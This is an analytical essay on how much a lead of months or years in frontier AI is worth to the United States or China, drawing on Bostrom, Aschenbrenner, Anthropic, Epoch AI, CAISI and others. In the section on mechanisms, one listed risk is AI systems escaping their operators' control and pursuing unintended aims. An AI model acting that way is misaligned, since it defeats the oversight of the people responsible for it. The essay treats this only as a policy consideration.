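# What a lead of a few years in frontier AI is worth for deterrence, military power and economic influence

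## The claim that being ahead in AI brings power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China compete to build them, and many people in both governments expect the country that stays ahead to gain military and economic power over the other. A country's lead is the time between when it reaches a level of AI capability and when its rival does. In 2026, most estimates put the American lead over China at months, but much policy rests on what a lead of a few years would be worth.

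Governments took up the question in earnest after 2017, when China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes that aim as aspirational. In 2018 Xi Jinping convened the Politburo to study AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes this as one of the first times the top leadership explicitly treated AI as a lever of national power. The US government uses export controls (legal limits on selling goods, software or services to named countries or users) to keep the best AI chips out of China. Those chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. The controls cost American firms sales, so they make sense only if the delay they impose on China is worth that loss.

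### What kind of AI, and what kind of power

Much of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for systems that reach human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead uses "powerful AI" for systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything intellectual. It matters which kind of AI an author means, because a year's lead in AI that can do ordinary office work is very different from a year's lead in AI that outthinks every living scientist.

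Deterrence is preventing an action by making the adversary expect it to fail or to bring too much harm in return. In deterrence by denial, the defender persuades the attacker that the attack will fail, for instance by hardening its networks or defending a coastline well. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, in the extreme case with nuclear weapons. Better AI might help with either, or might weaken a rival's ability to do either. The military balance is what each side's forces could achieve against the other's in a war, which can differ greatly from a count of ships and tanks. Economic influence is the ability to change what other governments do by granting or withholding markets, money or technology.

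### Five premises

The claim that a lead brings power needs each of the following to hold.

1. One state gets ahead. Researchers can check this by running both countries' best models on the same tests. The tests measure the capability gap (how much better the leader's systems are on a given date), which analysts then have to translate into time.
2. The lead lasts long enough. The relevant evidence is how quickly followers have matched earlier frontier models, how much they gain from theft and from distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one in order to copy its abilities), and how far AI systems speed up AI research for whoever owns the best ones.
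3. The leading state can turn the capability into military or economic means. Procurement records, military operations and the results that firms get from adopting AI all bear on this.
4. Rivals cannot offset those means in time. A rival might copy the capability, or blunt it with something that has nothing to do with AI, such as more missile launchers. Studies of nuclear forces and of cyber defence are the best guide.
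5. The means change what rivals do. A state can own a superior weapon and find that its adversary concedes nothing. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical test. Evidence on how rivals react to falling behind also belongs here, since they may choose sabotage or a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

How long a lead must be to bring power depends on how quickly each side can put AI to use. Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn an available AI capability into something its forces or economy can use. Suppose the leader reaches a capability at time zero and has a conversion time of C₁, while the rival reaches it after a lead of L and has a conversion time of C₂. The leader can use the capability from C₁ onwards and the rival from L + C₂ onwards, so the leader's period of advantage, when only it can use the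 capability, is L + C₂ − C₁. If this number is negative, the rival can use the capability first despite reaching it later. A one-year lead gives no period of advantage if the leader takes three years to field a system that the rival fields in two. The same lead gives a three-year advantage if the rival takes two years longer than the leader to field the system.

Turning new technology into military capability often takes a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that the United States might be unable to modify its nuclear deterrent as fast as an adversary with AI could find ways to defeat it. It gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles. Formal construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Such delays could also limit what a country gains from leading in AI, because a state that needs eleven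 years to build a submarine may also need many years to exploit a new design for one.

### From Bostrom to a lead of months

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest version of the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* quotes his definition: an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom was asking what the front-runner in building superintelligence could do, whether or not it was a state. Patell and Guest use a version for states, defining it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. They doubt that this is attainable, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which requires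 many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to national leads. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when it was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. By his figures, the coalition suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He also expects the leader's economy to outgrow its rivals', with growth rates that could plausibly reach tens of percent a year once robots do physical work. He expects the leader to be able to destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

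The comparison with Iraq depends on how many years of military progress each year of AI lead is worth. Aschenbrenner supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so each calendar year would bring ten or more years of progress. At ten, a lead of two to three years would equal the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in the Gulf War. Without that acceleration, a two-year lead in AI would be worth only two years of military technology, a gap that armed forces routinely face. The comparison is also imperfect because the coalition had already deployed its technology and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

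Aschenbrenner's best-known claim, that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", requires more than the tenfold rate, at which a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. He makes the claim conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that only a few months separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. He suggests that just having the first superintelligences might be decisive, even before anyone deployed them widely, because they could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking. This in effect assumes that the leader's conversion time is close to zero. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow the process.

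Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a wider family of such views, which they call the dominance doctrine. Its proponents reason that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The leader would then use its AI to develop new weapons, and finally use or threaten to use them to stop everyone else's AI programmes. On this view even a small initial lead lasts, so the second premise follows. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that very advanced AI might well be decisive against a competitor with today's systems, but a competitor in a close race would have systems only slightly behind the leader's. Descriptions of what superintelligence could do to a present-day army don't account for that difference.

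### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *2028*, the most prominent recent statement of the claim that being ahead in AI brings power. *2028* recommends that the United States and its allies try to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China in frontier capabilities.

In the favourable scenario, American policymakers tighten chip controls and curb distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. American AI also spreads through the world economy, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI rules and trade. Anthropic adds that an overwhelming AI advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Alongside that claim it describes better cyber defence, which is deterrence by denial against one kind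 of attack.

In the unfavourable future, the controls stay leaky and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces, sells cheap, adequate systems abroad, and shifts the balance of power in its favour despite its slightly weaker models. Anthropic therefore accepts that a lead in models is not enough. It names four fronts of competition and ranks model capability highest, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution, and political resilience during the economic transition.

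Anthropic also claims that a government can field a new military capability, such as autonomous targeting or vulnerability discovery, in "weeks, not years". This is hard to reconcile with the unfavourable scenario, where speed of adoption decides the outcome. Both can be true if they concern different uses, since a hacking tool may enter service within weeks while a logistics corps takes years to reorganise. In that case, the estimate of weeks applies to some capabilities but not to military power in general.

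Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells frontier models in competition with Chinese developers, and the measures it recommends would restrict those competitors' chips, stop them from learning from its models and promote American AI abroad. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic made a similar argument to investors, predicting that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents the same pattern across the industry, from newspaper advertisements to congressional hearings, though it acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Anthropic's interest doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to want estimates of its central numbers, especially the weeks needed for fielding, from somebody with less to gain.

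### How capability might become geopolitical power

Stokes's report for CNAS is useful here because he simply stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, and then asks what would follow for the United States and China. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between them:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
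- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims that their operators did not intend
- downstream political effects.

Not all of these favour the country that gets there first. A leader could lose control of its own systems, or AI could unsettle its politics before strengthening its army. Stokes also warns that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It would have to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and converting it into dominance might sometimes prove unworkable. He recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first. That advice makes sense only if a country that comes second can still catch up.

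Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, questions a related assumption in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*: that AGI is something a country either has or lacks, and that getting it brings an immediate jump in military capability. If capability arrives gradually, there may be no date on which the leader suddenly gains a new kind of power. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that whether a lead brings power depends on how the technology develops. He writes that superintelligence within three to five years would transform geopolitics, but that it is not a given.

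*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers whether the leader in AI might reach a decisive position through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, examines when an early lead in AGI would produce lasting economic dominance and when the gains would be temporary. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that whoever spreads AI through industry first will gain the most economically, and that China is probably doing this faster.

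### Useful, large and decisive advantages

Stefan Bauschard's newsletter post *The Race to What?* (2026) asks what the leader in AI is ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. Much of the confusion he complains of comes from failing to distinguish between advantages of very different sizes.

A useful advantage lets a state do something better or more cheaply than it otherwise could. For example, Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. A large advantage changes who would probably win a war, or what terms a government can get in a negotiation. A decisive advantage leaves every rival with no tolerable way to refuse the leader's demands, now or later. Against a nuclear-armed state, that requires overcoming its second-strike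 capability, which is its ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

Evidence that a lead brings a useful advantage does not show that the advantage would be large, let alone decisive. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War figures show a large advantage over a state without nuclear weapons, but he concludes that a couple of years' lead would mean "complete dominance" over a state that has them. Anthropic is more careful. Its evidence mostly shows useful advantages, and it concludes that a lead would bring a large one, but it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. Sceptics make the opposite mistake. The Cipher Brief article says that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive or permanent advantage. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether two years of better cyber tools or faster weapons research would be worth a great deal.

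Rival governments can also misjudge the size of an advantage. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary that believes a decisive American advantage is coming may take extreme preventive action, even if no such advantage is technically possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that nuclear-armed states would go to war over AI, but also notes that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A country with a large but not decisive lead could therefore face the dangers of a decisive lead without gaining its benefits.

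## How large the lead is and how it is measured

People who say that the United States leads China in AI may mean that it is ahead in time, that its AI is more capable, that its companies have more compute, or that its firms, government offices and armed forces make more use of the AI they have. A country can be ahead on one of these four and behind on another. The United States is clearly ahead on compute, but the size of its lead depends on what one counts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published in Freedom Frequency in November 2026, compares the two countries' total compute and gives a factor of seven. AI Futures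 Project's *Why America Wins* uses a factor of five.

IFP converts its factor of 16 in compute into a lead of about 13 months. The lead isn't many years because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and at that rate Wang's factor of seven would give a lead of about nine months. China's measured lag is well short of 13 months, which IFP attributes to distillation.

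The case for China is strongest on how widely AI is used. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American strategy as a bet on frontier models and the Chinese one as a bet on deployment at scale, with cheap, adequate models spreading through the domestic economy and into export markets. Wang also credits China with the better coordinated effort to integrate AI throughout its economy. These are judgements about strategy, and the revenue figures favour the United States. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Revenue is a poor measure of use, though, because most of the Chinese companies give their best models away.

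Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who talk about China catching up often mistake stated ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

### Turning test scores into months

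Analysts estimate a lead in time by finding the date when the leader first reached the rival's best score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. No Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. The lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025 and never fell below four.

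The measured lead depends on which American release one counts from, because new models arrive weeks or months apart. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in a later edition of Epoch AI's index. That put it above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. The lag is five months if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to beat Kimi's score, and more than eight if one counts from GPT-5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01, favours fitting a smooth line through each side's releases and measuring the time between the lines, which avoids having to choose a release.

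All of these figures measure how long ago the American frontier stood where the Chinese frontier stands now. US policymakers would like to know how long China will take to match today's best American model, and the two numbers agree only if China advances at the pace the United States did. 80,000 Hours tells its audience to expect China to produce an equivalent of the most powerful American AI about six months later. That forecast may be right, but the measured lag cannot confirm it in advance.

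### Why the estimates can be wrong

Analysts can only date the models they know about. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly, so the ChinaTalk article adds two months to Epoch's figure. Public release dates could also overstate the American lead. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China may well have very good models that it keeps private, but he gives no evidence of a particular one. Release dates seem more likely to understate the lead, though the two-month adjustment is one author's guess.

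Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, or report only the tests on which their models score well. The best evidence of how much this matters is an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By DeepSeek's published results, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and found V4 closer in capability to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated lead by six months, a difference as large as most estimates of the lead itself.

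Some tests have become so easy that good models score as well as better ones. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a set of difficult hacking problems GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 an estimated 32%. An average dominated by mathematics would therefore make the two models look nearly equal.

For this reason, a lead expressed as a percentage is hard to interpret. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. In June, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI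 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, a shortfall of 28%. New American models account for some of the increase since October, but the real gap is very unlikely to have grown ninefold in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis had also changed its method in ways that hurt Chinese models.

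The gap looks smallest just after a strong Chinese release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Even at launch, it was weaker in some fields than its ranking suggested. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* considered how such a small model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could match the leading public American ones. Epoch later put the same model six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware.

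Finally, several of the best studies compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than comparing countries. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the two comparisons usually give similar answers. But there are exceptions. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI has published an open-weight model. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, a study of open-weight models would overstate the American lead.

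### The estimates in 2026

Four estimates come with a published method. Three appear above, and the fourth is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
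| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average, 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

The apparent fall in the lag from seven months to four in early 2026 comes mostly from differences in how Epoch AI defined its two figures. In the open-weight study, Epoch repeatedly resampled the test results to allow for chance. It used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. By the generous standard, the open-weight lag had grown slightly, from an average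 of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four.

AISI, by contrast, found that the lead shrank from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The mid-2026 range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also warns against using these results to infer anything about other capabilities. DeepSeek V4, for example, was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks but eight months behind across CAISI's five fields.

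Most figures that circulated in the autumn of 2026 are judgements. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Wang gave six to nine months in November, the same range that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, had given in June. In December, 80,000 Hours gave six and a half months. Tom's Hardware projected that the lead could grow to nine months as Washington closed loopholes in chip rental and American companies made distillation harder.

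This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the estimates may come from the same few measurements. Sullivan, Wang and Sacks gave no method, and ChinaTalk's article starts from Epoch's work. Six to nine months still seems the best current estimate of the lead in general capability. CAISI's estimate of eight months supports it, as does Epoch's average after allowing for unreleased American models. All the current estimates are under a year, so the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to lock in would be a large increase.

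### From months to capability

A lead of a given length means a larger gap in capability when models improve faster. The American frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that models without that training improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lead is a gap of about 8 points at the faster rate, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but would be only 3.5 points at the slower rate. A 24-month lead at the faster rate would be 28 points, somewhat more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

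CAISI uses a statistical model to estimate each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

A third measure is task length, the time a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete unaided. If task length doubles every D months, the models of a leader L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower's models can.

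| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

The doubling time matters far more for long leads than for short ones. For a seven-month lead, the two columns differ by a factor of less than two, and for a 24-month lead, by a factor of six. The rate is also uncertain. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months, but in April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, so the current rate is probably faster. The factor of 64 also depends on a fast rate holding for two years.

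Even a correct factor would measure the lead in task length, not in power. Suppose Chinese models could complete tasks that take a person eight hours, and American models could complete tasks 64 times as long, which would take a person 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. This advantage would be very valuable for long problems that few people can solve and that are hard to divide, as in some weapons research. It would be worth much less where the rival could divide the work into eight-hour tasks and have people combine the results, or where an army needed more ammunition rather than better analysis.

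Cost can also favour the follower. AISI calculated from advertised prices that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. For jobs the weaker model already does reliably, a price about 45 times lower may be worth more than a few months of extra capability. AISI's tests also use simulated networks with no active defenders, so a model that gets further through them than its rival might still fail against a military network whose operators are trying to stop it.

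## Whether a lead widens or closes

An American lead of six to nine months could grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, or vanish before anyone gets much use from it. The outcome depends on how much being ahead helps a country get further ahead, and on how much easier it is to copy an advance than to make one.

### Why the leader might pull away

Better AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest improvements, so the companies that have them can make the next advance sooner. More compute lets those companies try more ideas. Better models also attract customers and investors, whose money buys more compute. A follower can do the same, but with weaker models, less compute and less money.

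Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a model improves by one point on the ECI, making the researchers who use it more productive. On past trends, 10% more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 10%, so training a model of a given capability takes correspondingly less compute. Tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. The acceleration sustains itself if the first point leads to at least one more, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

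Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Anthropic's staff said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit. The researchers think the staff very probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower still. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

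A loop too weak to sustain itself can still favour the leader. At the recent pace of progress, the American lead is about eight ECI points. At 9% a point, American researchers would be twice as productive with their own best models as with China's. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times in total. If that was the benefit of all 16 points, the American advantage would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times. It would be smaller still for research as a whole, which also needs chips, and over any Chinese researchers with access to American models.

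### What AI has done for AI research so far

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

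These figures show how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Anthropic compiled them from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Its engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, but human code review is now the bottleneck, as The Decoder reported. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would still go less than twice as fast.

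Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A smaller speed-up is still possible, and progress that was 50% faster would matter a great deal between rivals seven months apart. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of its earlier models, warns that staff surveys about AI's benefits are hard to calibrate. It adds that research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it. OpenAI evidently finds AI's help worth the compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

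Chips may limit research more than programming does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, better coding models add little. The United States would still benefit, because it has far more compute for experiments. New algorithms also appear to help more at larger scale, with efficiency rising by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones. A Chinese company that copies an American method but runs it on fewer chips may therefore gain less from it.

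Any acceleration could also be narrow or brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, so the American lead might widen in hacking tools but hardly change in military campaign planning. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

A lead also reinforces itself through revenue, but more slowly. Most of what AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers, so a follower with patient backers can keep up for a while despite low sales. Political opposition can also hold back the leader's efforts to add compute. Local resistance helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

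### Why followers catch up

Repeating a result costs less than discovering it, because a follower doesn't have to pay for the first company's failed attempts. The follower knows from the start that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites estimates that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

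Much of the knowledge needed to catch up is public. By Abiri's figures, developers released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023 as open source, up from 44% the year before. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop someone who changes jobs from using general know-how.

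A rival that stole a model's weights, the trained parameters that contain its abilities, would immediately close the gap on that model, but it would still need chips to run the model and the skill to build its successor. Abiri cites the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model and a breach at OpenAI the same year that exposed details of its internal work, but neither gave a rival state the weights of a leading closed model.

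### How much distillation contributes

Distillation attracted the most official attention in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Caixin Global, 2026). On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how Chinese companies develop AI (quoted in CyberScoop).

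SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies list the American models each Chinese company queried and the skills it sought. They say, for example, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 in training Kimi K3, and that Z.ai collected billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

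The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry had already denied similar claims about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, in a statement that appears in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

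The detail in the advisory and the earlier complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI make it very likely that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. Beijing's role is much less clear. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

It is also unclear how much the American outputs improved the Chinese models. That cannot be determined from a list of queries; it would require comparing the same model trained with and without those outputs. The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, but two of the models on the list it queried, Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1 appeared in January 2025, so they could have helped only with later versions.

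In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kimi K3 fits that description, because it ranked high at launch but had weak cyber results.

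The Institute for Progress expects compute alone to produce a 13-month lead, but the measured lead is six to nine months. If distillation explains the whole difference, it shortens the lead by roughly four to seven months. Published ideas, experienced staff and good Chinese engineering could also explain some of the difference, so the effect of distillation may be smaller.

Distillation is also limited because a company cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot query. If the unreleased models inside American labs speed up research, they give the leader's feedback loop a head start that distillation cannot remove.

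### A simple model of catching up

Suppose China is seven months behind the United States and covers twelve months of past American progress in nine months. It then gains three months on the United States every nine months and closes the gap in 21 months. If China instead needs fifteen months to cover the same ground, its lag grows by three months every fifteen months. In general, if the follower needs m months to cover twelve months of the leader's progress, the lag changes by 1 − 12/m months each month.

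Modest differences in speed therefore take a long time to produce a long lead. If China needs fifteen months to cover twelve months of American progress (m = 15), the lag would take about two years to grow from seven months to twelve, and seven years to reach 24. For the lag to reach 24 months within two years, China would have to take 41 months to cover the same progress. Anthropic's target for 2028 is plausible at its lower end, but the upper end would require either a collapse in China's rate of progress or a very large acceleration in America's.

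An acceleration would take time to show up in the measured lag. If American progress doubled in speed today while China's continued at its old pace, China's measured lag would stay at seven months for the next seven months, because China would still be reaching capabilities that the United States had before the acceleration. The capability gap would start growing immediately, but the lag would start growing only after those seven months, by six months a year. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that AI has not yet begun to pull the leader ahead.

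The capability gap can also grow when the lead in time stays constant. Suppose China repeats everything the United States does exactly seven months later, including the acceleration. If both countries speed up from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, the gap grows from about eight points to about 16.

The follower's speed is fixed in the model, but a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Suppose China's own research would move it forward at half the American pace, and copying adds speed in proportion to its lag. If copying supplies the other half at a lag of seven months, the two countries advance at the same pace and the lag stays at seven months. If the United States then made copying half as effective, the lag would grow to 14 months and stop there. The proportions are invented, but this mechanism could explain why America's large advantage in compute has produced a fairly stable lead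 instead of an ever-growing one. It also suggests that restricting access to American models would lengthen the lead only up to a point.

### The dispute over durable leads

Abiri uses the term "durable lead assumption" for the belief that a burst of speed can produce a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly erase. The main evidence against it comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answers better. The best American model's margin over the best Chinese model on the site fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These gaps narrowed while the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

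Later figures weaken the case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), part of the series that supplied Abiri's numbers, put the gap between the two countries at 2.7%. It also found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The gap on MMLU probably collapsed partly because both countries' models were nearing the maximum score. Measured in time, the Chinese lag never fell below four months. Chinese companies have shown that they can stay close behind, but they have not yet caught up.

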